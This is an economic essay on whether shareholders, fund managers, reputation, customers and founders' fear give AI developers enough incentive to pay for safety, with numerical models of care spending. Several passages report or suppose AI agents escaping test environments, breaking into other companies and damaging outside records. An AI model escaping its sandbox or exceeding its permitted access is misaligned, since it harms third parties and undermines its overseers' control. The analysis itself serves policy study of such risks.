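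This shareholder would want the AI company to take care even if no court made it pay. If the company escaped liability and kept all its customers, she would still lose $3 trillion and want it to spend about $6.7 billion on care. Damages can reduce her interest in prevention when some of the money goes to other companies she owns, because it offsets part of her loss. Suppose the whole $5 trillion fell on victims, 60 percent of it on listed companies, and the AI company paid out its $1.5 trillion in damages. She would get $0.9 trillion of that back, so her net loss would be $3.6 trillion and she would want $7.5 billion spent on care.

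### What a portfolio leaves out

These numbers overstate how much care a universal owner would want, because they place so little of the harm outside the stock market. If other listed companies lost $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion, and households, governments and unlisted businesses bore the rest, a universal owner would want only about $6.1 billion spent on care. Much of the world's economic activity takes place in small firms and on farms that no index fund can buy. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023), a study of climate change, examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which investors trade like shares. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its economic output, but they provided only 8 percent of the revenue of the companies in these funds.

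A portfolio's value also doesn't count deaths as losses. Suppose weeks without power and transport killed a million people, and a regulator valued preventing each death at $10 million, a little below the usual figure in American government analysis. The total harm would rise from $5 trillion to $15 trillion, and society's best level of care would rise to about $16 billion. The universal owner would still want $8.5 billion of care, unless the deaths also reduced corporate profits.

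Her interests can even conflict with those of people who own no shares. Tallarita's example is a company that moves its offices away from a rising sea, which protects its shareholders but leaves its neighbors exposed to flooding. An AI developer could similarly build emergency protections for its large corporate customers and do little for households whose bank accounts or medical records its agents might damage.

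Universal owners also gain if AI makes their other companies more profitable, which gives them a reason to oppose delay. Suppose each $1 billion spent on care postpones a model long enough that other listed companies miss out on $1 billion in wage savings. For society this is mostly a transfer between shareholders and workers, so the best level of care is still $9 billion. For a universal owner it doubles the cost of care, so she would want only about $5.7 billion. If the delay instead postponed a medical breakthrough, society would lose too and should also accept less care.

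### Do fund managers act like universal owners?

Most people who own the whole market do so through a fund, whose manager votes the shares and talks to the companies. Law professors have debated whether managers act on their investors' interest in the whole portfolio, though nearly all of that debate has been about climate change.

Madison Condon argued in 2020 that an owner of the whole market should want to stop such damage "at the source", as Tallarita recounts. Gordon made a similar case in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), and stressed that it doesn't ask investors to give up returns for the good of society, because lower climate risk would make their own portfolios safer. Some large investors have talked this way too. In 2017 the head of Japan's government pension fund said that its returns depended mainly on the market as a whole, so it would hire social and environmental experts to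 try to improve them.

Tallarita doubts that much will come of this, partly because fund managers control so little. Among 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index, about two-thirds of the market value was in companies whose insiders owned more than 5 percent of the shares. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94 percent was in companies whose insiders owned more than 20 percent. These insiders usually have much of their wealth in one company and little reason to sacrifice its profits to benefit others.

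Tallarita also argues that fund managers care too little about the distant future. An investor who owns 1 percent of the world economy and discounts future gains at 2 percent a year would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. At 7 percent, closer to the return stock market investors expect, she would pay at most $2 million. This objection is much weaker for AI, because the danger may be only years away. To prevent a $1 trillion loss in five years, the same investor would pay up to about $9.1 billion at the lower rate and $7.1 billion at the higher one.

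A harder problem is that one manager runs many funds with different interests, and owes a legal duty to the investors in each. Tallarita simulated a cut in emissions that reduced the value of oil companies by $1 trillion and raised the value of all other companies by $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund, with $411.5 billion of assets, would gain $2.6 billion, while its energy fund, with only $25.3 billion, would lose $4.2 billion. State Street's funds would lose money overall, even though the market as a whole would gain $200 billion. BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds would gain overall, but their energy funds would still lose. Condon thinks that managers can favor the whole portfolio with little legal risk, since American regulators had punished a fund manager for conflicted voting only once. Tallarita replies that investors in the energy funds could leave.

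This conflict would be milder for AI, at least while care costs little relative to the companies' value. If the $1.5 trillion developer raised its spending on care from $4.5 billion to the $8.5 billion a universal owner would choose, its shareholders would together lose about $1.7 billion on average, after accounting for the lower risk of ruin. That is about 0.1 percent of the company's value, compared with roughly 17 percent for the oil companies in Tallarita's simulation. Other listed companies would gain $4.6 billion. Few investors in a technology fund would notice the loss, but a long pause in development could cost them far more.

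The way fund managers are paid may be the biggest obstacle. The extra care in this example is worth about $2.9 billion to shareholders as a group. If a manager holds a tenth of all shares for its clients, they gain $290 million. Simkovic notes that some funds covering nearly the whole American market charge only 0.03 percent a year. At that rate, the manager would collect about $90,000 more in annual fees, which might not pay for one employee who understood AI safety. Its competitors would benefit just as much from the safer market without paying anyone. Such low fees are very good for savers, but they give managers little reason to spend money pressing an AI company to be more careful.

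Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that diversified investors would gain overall, given the practical obstacles. Rose notes that these investors have other ways to deal with the harm their companies do to each other.

### The record on climate change

Some evidence suggests that pressure from large fund managers works. A 2021 study by José Azar and colleagues, cited by Tallarita, found that companies tended to reduce their carbon emissions after the three big managers increased their stakes. But the managers might have wanted this for other reasons. They may have expected stricter regulation, which would hurt a polluting company's own profits, or wanted to attract customers who worry about the climate.

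The best-known victory is just as hard to interpret. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 percent of Exxon's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board with the help of the big index fund managers. It had argued mainly that Exxon was neglecting its own long-term value, which an investor who owned only Exxon shares could also accept. Two years later Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, another oil producer, for about $60 billion.

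Investors have also worked together through alliances such as Climate Action 100+. Miazad considers these alliances effective and argues that they don't replace regulation but help companies comply with it. But the alliances have proved fragile. State Street and JPMorgan's fund business left Climate Action 100+ in 2024. Later that year, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. Fund managers who asked every leading AI developer to slow down could face a similar lawsuit.

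Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock question whether directors may legally harm their own company to help shareholders' other investments. Gordon (2023) replies that courts already let directors accommodate a controlling shareholder. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, for example, the court allowed a parent company to take large dividends from its subsidiary to pay for its own oil exploration, which left the subsidiary short of cash. The comparison is imperfect because the subsidiary's other shareholders got their share of the dividends, whereas someone who owned only AI shares would help pay for the extra care but gain nothing from the protection of other companies. Kahan and Rock's objection has less force at Anthropic and OpenAI because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects.

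Some supporters of the universal-owner idea would rather change the law than wait for fund managers to act. Enriques and Romano would have corporate law give more influence to shareholders who care about their whole portfolio, but only at companies "central" to the economy, where a failure could spread widely. Other companies would go on maximizing their own value. An AI developer whose models thousands of businesses depend on would be a natural candidate for such rules.

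Armour and Gordon would instead make bank directors and executives personally liable to their own company if their misconduct contributed to large losses. Shareholders could sue on the company's behalf before it went bankrupt. The case against TEPCO's former executives shows how hard such lawsuits are to win after an unprecedented disaster. Armour and Gordon also admit they are much surer of the problem than of their solution.

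### Who owns shares in the AI companies

Universal owners have little influence over Anthropic so far. Intropic, an analytics firm quoted by The Korea Times, estimates that index funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares in the company's offering by the end of 2026. But the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion, so the funds would own less than 2 percent of it. The funds' stake will grow if early investors and employees sell. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company also set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. Some of them may have much of their savings in Anthropic, so they would have more to fear from its collapse than universal owners do, but less reason to care about damage to others.

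The seven companies that took part in Anthropic's private sale have more complicated interests. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC all supply AI companies with chips or computing power. An economy-wide AI disaster could hurt them badly, because governments might restrict the models that run on their products. But they also earn more when developers buy more computers, so they have a reason to want fast growth as well as safety. Together they paid $26 billion, about 1.7 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation and much less than the $111 billion Anthropic has promised to pay Google alone for computing.

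Owning shares in several developers could still make caution cheaper for investors. Suppose Anthropic postpones a model for more testing and loses $10 billion of value, $6 billion of which goes to its competitors because customers switch. An investor with 1 percent of Anthropic and nothing else loses $100 million. An investor with 1 percent of every developer loses only $40 million, because her other shares gain $60 million. If investors like her controlled the industry, developers would have less reason to race each other, but also less reason to compete on price, which is why competition authorities worry about common ownership. Tallarita cites a study by Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino, which estimates that the growth of common ownership between 1994 and 2018 transferred a great deal of wealth from consumers to companies.

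Google and Microsoft, however, have larger stakes in some developers than in others. Google competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Each would probably gain more if its main AI investment took customers from Anthropic than it would lose on its Anthropic shares. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found in January 2025 that, through partnerships of this kind, large cloud companies had obtained rights to consult with developers and some control over them. The developers had also committed to spend much of the invested money on the cloud companies' services. The rights could help an investor insist on better safeguards, but the spending commitments mainly encourage developers to use more computing power.

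Shareholders of the larger technology companies have already voted on AI risks. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 each received less than a fifth. The founders hold most of the votes at both companies, and support was much higher among the other shareholders. None of these proposals was binding, and publishing a report costs very little. A universal owner who wanted Alphabet to spend billions more on controllability, or to postpone a model, would be asking for much more than these rejected proposals did.

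## What reputation and lost customers can deter

Shareholders who lose a vote on AI safety can still sell their shares. Customers can buy from another company, engineers can take another job and lenders can charge more interest. If enough of them do this after misconduct, the company loses value even if no court orders it to pay anything. The reputational penalty is the fall in a company's value after misconduct, excluding fines, damages and repair costs. It consists of the future profit the company loses because customers, staff and investors offer it worse terms.

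Losing business could penalize an AI company in some cases where liability law does not. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, and courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, but customers can cancel a subscription without going to court. However, victims can withdraw their business only if they already deal with the company. A hospital that uses Claude can stop paying Anthropic after an accident, but that option isn't available to a hospital that loses its records to an escaped agent and never bought anything from Anthropic.

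### Fraud and pollution

Economists usually estimate the penalty with an event study. They measure how far a company's share price falls when the news comes out, beyond what market-wide movements would explain, and subtract the legal costs. The rest is their estimate of lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases in which US federal authorities took action against companies for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value. About a quarter of that loss came from correcting share prices that false accounts had inflated, about 9 percent from expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds, or roughly a quarter of a company's value, from lost reputation. On these figures, a company that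 had inflated its value by $10 million would lose that $10 million, plus $3.6 million in legal penalties and $27 million in reputation.

The estimate of lost reputation includes any other losses the economists failed to subtract, such as those from the disruption an investigation causes. But even if half of the estimate came from other losses, the other half would still be more than three times the legal penalties.

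Companies that pollute, by contrast, appear to lose little or nothing from damage to their reputations. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the study, it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days. The economists could document fines for only 148 violations, so the comparison with legal penalties rests on less than a third of the cases. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result, and they also found no significant reputational penalty on average for more recent violations.

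The likely reason is that fraud harms people who deal with the company, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. An investor who has seen false accounts will distrust the company's next set, but a builder who buys steel from a polluter still gets good steel. In the fraud cases, Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers or suppliers take on trust.

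Loss of control over an AI system probably falls between the two. OpenAI's agents harmed a company that was not using them, as a polluter harms its neighbors. But OpenAI's customers also learned something about a product they use, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment might ignore the limits a customer sets. The penalty should therefore be larger than for pollution, though these studies can't show how much larger.

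### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

DuPont, an American chemical company with an excellent reputation, used a chemical it called C8 to make the nonstick coating Teflon. From 1951 to 2013 it released C8 into the air, ground and water around its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's reasons for doing so from thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

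By 1984 DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in nature and built up in human blood. That year it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from nearby communities, and the samples contained C8. Executives met to decide whether to stop using the chemical or reduce emissions, but the company carried on and doubled production.

An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at its 1984 value. Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby, so the benefit to society would have far exceeded the cost. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, but nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Assuming the incinerator would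 have prevented all of them, it made financial sense for DuPont only if the company saw at least a 19 percent chance of getting caught.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont would have put the chance lower, because the victims needed several pieces of luck. For example, they found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxin to claim the cost of medical monitoring. Their reliance on luck is the weakest part of the argument, since almost any chain of events looks unlikely afterward and the victims might have caught DuPont some other way. The 19 percent figure also leaves out reputation. If DuPont had expected to lose another $100 million of value as customers and staff left, a chance of about 9 percent would have justified the incinerator.

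The documents do not show that executives consciously chose to harm people. A memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard. But when the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study C8 further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

DuPont was much more careful with its own staff than with the people who lived nearby. In 1981 it monitored seven babies of women who had worked with C8, and two had birth defects. It moved female workers out of the unit and set strict exposure limits for employees, but it did not warn the neighbors. Employees knew where they worked and could quit, but the neighbors did not know they had a reason to move away.

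Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation deters a company only if somebody discovers the harm and spreads the news, and enough customers, staff or investors believe it and are willing to act on it. DuPont could interfere with nearly every one of these steps. It numbered the copies of one memo about the chemical C8 and had them returned for shredding, and the local newspapers depended on its advertising.

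A large AI disaster would be hard to hide in this way, and the public would learn of it in days rather than decades. Near misses are easier to hide. A developer that fears bad publicity has the same reason not to search its own logs as DuPont had not to pay for a study. Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found, so this fear does not always prevent disclosure, but OpenAI's disclosure may have made silence look riskier.

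### Why reputation cannot be worth more than the company

A company's reputation is worth the extra profit it expects to earn because people trust it, and investors already count that profit in the company's market value. With its reputation at risk, a company can therefore lose more than a court could collect, but not more than the value of the whole company.

This is a big increase for Anthropic. It has roughly $235 billion in cash and short-term investments, but investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, or $1.1 trillion not counting employees' stock options and reserved shares. The table applies the earlier care model to the $5 trillion failure, using the higher valuation. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

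| What the company expects to lose | Amount at stake | Care chosen | Probability of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its cash and short-term investments | 235 | 1.2 | 0.92% |
| Its whole market value, because customers leave too | 1,500 | 4.5 | 0.37% |
| The full harm (society's best choice) | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% |

The threat of losing its customers would nearly quadruple Anthropic's spending on care and cut the risk by about 60 percent. This threat would work even if victims did not sue or could not prove their case, as long as customers knew who was responsible. But Anthropic would still spend only about half of what is best for society, because the harm would exceed the company's value by $3.5 trillion.

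With smaller accidents, the penalty can be larger than the harm. Suppose Anthropic caused the $10 billion failure, compensated everyone and then lost a quarter of its value, as companies did on average after accounting fraud. It would lose about $385 billion, more than 38 times the harm. Much of this would go to competitors that gained its customers, so that part would not be a loss to society. A company that fears for its reputation could therefore spend too much on preventing a $10 billion accident and too little on preventing a $5 trillion one.

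For reputation to deter carelessness, customers must also have a better alternative. After a very large disaster, they might distrust every AI company. Even a careful developer would then lose value because of a competitor's accident. If customers still needed AI and thought all the models equally dangerous, many might stay with the developer that caused the disaster.

If the AI systems that run a state's police and armed forces stopped obeying, the developer's owners could lose their whole investment, but the public would lose its government. If humans went extinct, the company would become worthless whether or not anyone had blamed it, so damage to its reputation would add nothing to the loss.

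### The case that customers will pay for control

The market arguably rewards controllability before any accident happens. A bank will not let AI agents move money unless it can limit what they do and stop them quickly. A developer that offers this control can sell more agents and charge more for them, so care increases its profits directly.

Some customers have enough influence to insist on controllable systems. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the article, sees misbehaving models as a more immediate question for investors than the threat to humanity, because misbehavior could keep AI companies from growing.

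*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this demand affects spending on safety. One developer sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The agencies lose money or customers from accidents, such as bad legal advice about a canceled booking. In the basic version, the developer loses nothing directly from these accidents.

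The model has four stages. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / N^β

where N is the total amount of effective safety training by the developer and the agency. Training cannot reduce a, which includes ordinary production costs. The second term is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β describes how quickly training reduces it.

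The agency adds training until another unit would cost more than it saves. Suppose β is 1, each unit of training costs the agency $1, and accidents reduce its profit by $400/N when there are N units. Its total cost, 400/N + N, is lowest when N is 20. The agency therefore adds 8 units if the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 12, and none if the developer has supplied 25.

The developer gains from safety because a safer model saves the agencies money, and the developer can charge for part of that saving. If there are ten agencies and they are still adding safety training themselves, each further unit of training the developer adds saves them $10 in total. A developer that charges subscriptions and has equal bargaining power gets $5 of this. It therefore stops adding training when another unit would cost more than $5, although the industry would benefit from any unit costing less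 than $10.

Competition, by contrast, pushes each agency to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. But competition also reduces profits, which can leave the agencies less able to invest. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can raise or lower total safety spending. An agency that used a free open-weight model would generally end up with less safety training, because no developer would be paying for training that benefits all the agencies.

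### When more liability reduces spending on safety

Tsoy then makes the developer, as well as the agencies, liable for accidents. Safety training can reduce part of this new liability, which encourages spending on safety. The rest remains however good the training is. It makes every sale less profitable, so the companies sell less and gain less from making the product safer.

In this version, the incentive to invest is proportional to the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unavoidable cost of a sale, multiplied by the accident cost that training can reduce. Suppose the gap is 50 cents and the reducible accident cost is 2 cents, which gives a product of 100. If new liability adds 5 cents to the unavoidable cost and 1 cent to the reducible cost, the product rises to 45 × 3 = 135, and with β at 1 an agency wants about 16 percent more training. If it adds 20 cents to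 the unavoidable cost instead of 5, the product falls to 30 × 3 = 90, and the agency wants about 5 percent less training than before the new liability.

Lower safety spending in the second case would not necessarily mean more accidents, because the companies would also sell less. Tsoy also assumes that unavoidable accidents will stay unavoidable, although strict liability might lead developers to find ways to prevent them. The result is a good reason to ask which accidents a developer could prevent before increasing its liability, but it does not show that liability usually backfires.

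If both the agencies and the developer can pay for accidents, moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer would change only the fee. The developer would charge more, and the agencies would pay the increase out of what they saved on accidents. But if an accident would bankrupt a small agency and not a large developer, moving the liability to the developer should increase the amount at stake.

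### What customers do not pay for

Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller, more common errors that extra training can reduce. Customers give developers less reason to prevent a catastrophe, partly because customers have limited assets too. Suppose a travel agency worth $50 million faces a 0.1 percent chance that its agents will do $10 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $10 million, but the agency can lose only $50 million, so it would pay at most about $50,000 to remove the risk. A developer that considered only this customer's demands would have little reason to prevent the accident.

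An economy-wide disaster would also hurt the agency even if it had bought nothing from the developer responsible. Switching to a safer developer protects the agency from mistakes by its own agents, but it hardly changes the risk of a disaster if other customers keep using the dangerous models. Customers together might lose trillions of dollars, so as a group they have good reason to pay for more care, but each would rather let the others pay.

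Customers may even pay for systems with fewer controls. They value agents that work without constant approval, so a developer that removes a safety check may gain business. Customers also want to be able to stop their own agents, but they may not want the developer to be able to stop every copy. An airline that ran its bookings on an AI model would lose money if the developer shut down every copy in an emergency, and it might prefer a supplier that promised never to do so.

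### Does preventing small failures prevent large ones?

Customers could still protect the public by accident if the measures they pay for also prevent disasters. In an extension of the model, Tsoy lets companies invest in several kinds of safety, each with its own training, so they choose how much to invest in each kind separately. A company might spend heavily on stopping a chatbot from insulting people and nothing extra on stopping an agent from escaping, if escapes don't harm its customers.

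The model assumes that spending to prevent everyday failures is separate from spending to prevent a disaster. This seems reasonable for insults and escapes, but less so for sealed test environments and live monitoring, which guard against both small and large failures. How well the assumption holds depends on how much of the everyday spending also helps prevent the disaster.

In the care model, Anthropic would spend $4.5 billion to prevent the $5 trillion failure if its whole market value were at stake. Suppose its customers also persuade it to spend $20 billion on preventing everyday failures, and 10 percent of that overlaps with disaster prevention, working as well as money spent directly on it. Anthropic would then have $2 billion of protection against the disaster and would buy only another $2.5 billion. The total would still be $4.5 billion, so the overlap would save the company money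 without making anyone safer. The public benefits only if the overlap is more than about 22 percent. At 45 percent, everyday spending would provide the $9 billion of protection that is best for society.

The overlap is probably larger for prevention than for containment. A better-sealed environment stops many kinds of escape, but an ordinary customer accident rarely requires a developer to shut down every copy of a model at once. Companies also constantly learn about small failures from customer complaints, but they can't learn this way whether their protection against a disaster works.

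### What happened to valuations in 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 are an imperfect test of how investors react. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was below that target but 47 percent above the March value. Anthropic's valuation rose 55 percent, from $965 billion in its previous private funding round to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO. The first trades valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

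The companies were growing so quickly that these increases could have happened despite a reputational penalty. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, and was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion but would have been worth $2 trillion without the incidents, its value still rose by 55 percent even though the incidents cost it a quarter of what it would have been worth, as much as the average company lost in reputation after accounting fraud.

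Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth without the incidents, and estimates of its actual value varied widely. In October the research firm New Constructs said it might be worth as little as $144 billion. With so much disagreement, even a loss of several hundred billion dollars in value from the incidents could go unnoticed. The incidents may also have impressed some investors, because agents that can break into well-defended companies are clearly capable.

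An event study of OpenAI or Anthropic would normally need a daily share price, and neither company's shares traded on a stock exchange that summer. Microsoft's shares did, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI. But a 10 percent fall from OpenAI's March value would have cost Microsoft about $23 billion, which is hard to separate from the ordinary movements in the value of a company worth trillions. Anthropic's listing will make the next incident easier to study.

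The incidents were also small and mostly harmed people who did no business with the companies, so based on the pollution studies, we would expect little penalty anyway. Investors' calm after these incidents is therefore weak evidence of how they would react if an escaped agent destroyed customers' data.

A high share price is also compatible with a serious risk of disaster. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". Suppose investors saw a 1 percent chance that Anthropic would cause a disaster that made its shares worthless. That risk would reduce the company's value by about 1 percent, or $15 billion at the offer price, whether the disaster cost the rest of the world $5 trillion or killed everyone.

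## Founders who say they fear the technology

If AI killed everyone, the founders of AI companies would lose their lives as well as the value of their shares. Some of them have warned for years that this could happen.

A founder who fears that her own technology might kill her has a reason to be careful that does not depend on any court. But her fear makes up for missing liability only if she really believes in the danger, would bear much of the loss herself, has the power to slow her company down, and uses that power even when it costs money. Few people at the top of the industry clearly have both the belief and the power. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, but in 2017 he called predictions of an AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Demis Hassabis takes the danger seriously, but he runs Google DeepMind for Alphabet, where others hold most of the votes.

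### What the warnings are worth

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in “risk of extinction”* (2023) reports.

Some founders have also given probabilities. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and in September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk said in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. Hassabis declined to give a number in July 2025 but called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible. In his best-known warning, from January 2023, Altman also gave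 no number but described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

These statements cover different events, and Amodei's could include disasters that people cause by misusing AI. None of them gives the chance that the speaker's own company causes the disaster, which matters most for how careful that company should be. A founder could believe that the industry has a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe and that her own company adds almost nothing to that risk.

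Critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the 2023 statement a "media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told the same outlet that the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The warnings might also be a form of bargaining. Altman proposed that governments license AI developers, and IT Brew notes the objection that licenses could give a few companies a monopoly.

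The marketing explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI product to advertise then. If talk of extinction helped to sell shares, Anthropic's prospectus would have been a good place for it. The prospectus does mention "existential risks", but thezvi finds the references brief and thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks they know about, so the prospectus's warnings are weak evidence of what the founders believe.

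Most of the founders probably do believe the danger is real, but they have kept building. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak about the risks and said he regretted his life's work, according to Observer's *Sam Altman, Grimes and Others Warn A.I. Poses an Extinction Threat* (2023). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

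### Why a small stake can make a founder more careful

Suppose a founder controls an AI company but owns only a fraction f of it. If the company spends x on care, her share of the bill is f × x. If the disaster happens, she loses f × A through her shares. She also suffers a personal loss, V, which is the amount of money she would find as bad to lose as living through (or dying in) the disaster, leaving her shares aside. She wants the company to choose the x that minimizes

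f × x + p(x) × (f × A + V)

Dividing everything by f does not change which x is best, and it gives

x + p(x) × (A + V/f)

This is the same calculation as the company's in the care model, but with A + V/f in place of A, so she runs the company as if it had V/f more to lose.

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times. Split equally, each founder's share would be one-seventieth of the company, or about $21 billion. Suppose one founder controlled the company alone and dreaded the $5 trillion failure as much as losing another $21 billion. Dividing that dread (V) by her share of the company (f) gives 70 × $21 billion, or $1,470 billion. If the company had $200 billion at stake, she would act as if it had $1,670 billion at stake. In billions of dollars, (1 + x)² = 0.02 × 1,670 = 33.4, so care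 rises from $1 billion to about $4.8 billion.

The effect is so large because other people pay for nearly all of the care. Each $1 billion the company spends costs the founder only about $14 million, but she feels all of the fear herself. If she owned the whole company, she would pay the full $1 billion, and the same fear would raise care only to about $1.1 billion. A larger stake would therefore make her less careful, provided the smaller stake still gave her control of the company.

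| Who decides | Amount she acts as if the company had at stake, in billions | Care chosen, in billions | Probability of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, on its finances alone | $200 | $1 | 1% |
| Founder who owns all of it, with V = $21 billion | $221 | $1.1 | 0.95% |
| Founder who owns 1/70 of it, with V = $21 billion | $1,670 | $4.8 | 0.35% |
| Society | $5,000 | $9 | 0.2% |

The result depends almost entirely on V, the value the founder places on her own life. If V were $10 million, about the figure American regulators would use, the level of care would hardly change. But a billionaire would presumably pay much more to stay alive. With V at $21 billion, she would pay $21 million to lower the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That is not extravagant for someone as rich as Dario Amodei, whose fortune WPXI puts at $22.7 billion after the first day of trading.

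V also depends on the kind of disaster. A founder has no reason to fear for her life if her company's agents do $10 billion of damage to other businesses. She would probably survive the $5 trillion failure too, and more comfortably than most people. If she valued her personal loss from it at $2 billion, care would be about $1.6 billion instead of $4.8 billion. Her fear should be strongest in the case of extinction, where courts can do nothing. So personal fear could be most useful for the disasters that liability law handles worst, but it is a poor substitute for liability in ordinary accidents.

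Anthropic's founders still have most of their money in the company. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, for about $280 million at $83 a share. That would keep a family rich if Anthropic failed, but it was less than 2 percent of each founder's holding. They have also said they will give 80 percent of their equity to charity, although WPXI points out that this commitment is voluntary. A founder who no longer counts that money as their own loses less when caution lowers the share price, but one with ambitious plans for spending it on good causes might be more eager for the price to rise.

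Her small stake also magnifies her other private motives, including the wish to win. Suppose each $1 billion of care delays her next model a little, and she would pay $14 million of her own money to avoid that delay because she wants to be first. This doubles what care costs her, and she now wants only about $3.1 billion of it. If she would pay $1 billion to avoid the same delay, she wants no care at all, despite her fear. A controlling founder with a small stake can therefore be much more careful or much more reckless than her company's finances suggest.

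### If somebody else would cause the disaster anyway

A founder may also reason that her caution achieves little because a competitor will cause the same disaster. Let r be the probability that a rival would do so, and assume for simplicity that this is independent of what her own company does. The total probability of disaster is then

r + (1 − r) × p(x)

Her own care can reduce only the second part, so only (1 − r) × V counts when she decides how much to spend. If r is 90 percent, she acts as if $347 billion were at stake and wants to spend about $1.6 billion on care. Amodei's estimate would imply an r of 25 percent if all of the danger came from other companies, and in that case she still wants to spend about $4.1 billion.

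This is a weaker excuse for carelessness than it first appears. A rival that builds an equally powerful model may not cause a disaster with it, and r includes only the disasters. A founder would have to be very pessimistic about her competitors before their recklessness removed most of her reason to be careful.

A better argument for staying in the race is that delay could increase r. Suppose an extra safety measure would cut her own company's chance of causing a disaster by 0.1 percentage points but would take so long that a less careful company took the lead. If that raised r by 0.2 points, the measure would make disaster more likely. Amodei relies on a hopeful version of this argument, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company at the frontier can show that responsible development is possible and so raise its competitors' standards, which would lower r.

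No one outside the companies can measure these effects, and the people inside have a stake in the result. Every developer can also make the same argument. If each of five companies believes it is more careful than the other four, all five will hurry, even though at least four of them are wrong.

The possibility of extinction weakens the founder's incentives further, because a rival's disaster would then destroy her shares as well as her life, so r reduces the value of everything she could protect. If a rival caused a smaller disaster, her company could at least avoid paying the damages.

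### Accepting the risk for the reward

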